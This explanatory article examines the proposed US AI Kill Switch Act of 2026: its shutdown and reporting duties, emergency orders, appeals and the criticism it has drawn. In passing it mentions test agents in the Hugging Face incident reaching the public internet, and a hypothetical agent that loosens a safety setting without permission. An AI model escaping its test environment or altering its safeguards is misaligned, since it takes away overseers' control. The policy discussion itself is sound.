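The US government stopped two AI models in June 2026 without a law written for the purpose. The Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. As Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains, Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. An order that covers only some users can therefore stop a system for all of them if the company can't apply it selectively. The department lifted the controls later that month. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's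 conclusion that the government has enormous power over such models but no coherent rules for using it.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident. The bill would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company also offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through CISA, would revise these definitions every year.

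A covered company would have to be able to do four things: stop the model from running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. In writing the rules, DHS would have to consider a graduated set of measures:

- slowing the system or reducing its computing power or users' access
- disabling particular capabilities
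- suspending the system
- shutting it down
- moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version

When writing the rules, DHS would also have to consider the risk that such a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. But the separate clause on emergency orders requires only that the action be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. It would be safer to explicitly require DHS to check, before each order, whether hospitals or power companies depend on the system.

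DHS could issue an emergency order after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a covered incident had occurred. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. DHS would then have to verify compliance through an audit, an on-site inspection or another technical review. This requirement is sound because, as in a drill, an acknowledgement doesn't prove that the order was carried out. The bill doesn't require routine drills, although the rules made under it could.

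The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. DHS would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The rule defaults to a stop, because the system would stay off during any delay. Penalties would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

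Apart from these appeals, the bill contains no procedure for a restart. It sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one. A company that had repaired the fault would depend on the department's discretion or on the court. If the bill followed machine safety practice, it would name who may clear the system and what that person has to check.

### Arguments for and against the bill

Supporters argue that voluntary promises aren't enough. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI points out that no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut their systems down. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the requirement to brakes, which let cars go faster, and expects customers to trust controllable systems with more important work. The release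 also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll shows that the idea is popular, but it is probably a poor guide to how voters would judge the bill's details.

The main technical objection to a mandatory stop is that it creates a vulnerability. An opinion article, CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, compares it to the Clipper chip, a 1993 US government encryption chip with built-in access for the authorities. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip a year later. The article acknowledges that the comparison is limited, since the chip endangered secrecy and the bill would endanger availability. It warns that attackers could exploit the switch once banks, power grids and water systems depend on AI agents, and that foreign governments may avoid American systems that Washington can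 turn off.

The word "backdoor" overstates the change for a model that runs on its developer's own servers, because the developer can already switch those servers off. There is still a danger, because a fast central control is a more attractive target than a slow procedure involving several teams. The measures against abuse described above would matter more if the law made such controls universal. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that businesses would need a second model ready in case the government took the first offline. Businesses already need a second model in case the developer of the first has an ordinary outage.

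Another objection is that the bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test, mostly using a model the company had not released. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exemption ended when the agents reached the public internet. But the bill does not define "other structured testing". Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems that incident caused. Ending the exemption whenever a system leaves its test environment would remove the doubt.

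The definition of an incident may also be too broad. It includes unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage, but also any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. That category has no minimum level of harm, so read literally it could include an agent that loosens one safety setting without permission. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) criticises proposals for kill switches because it remains unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. This bill names the department and lists the measures, so the criticism applies most strongly to when using them would be justified.

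The bill has not advanced since its introduction. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. If Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027, the bill lapses and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.
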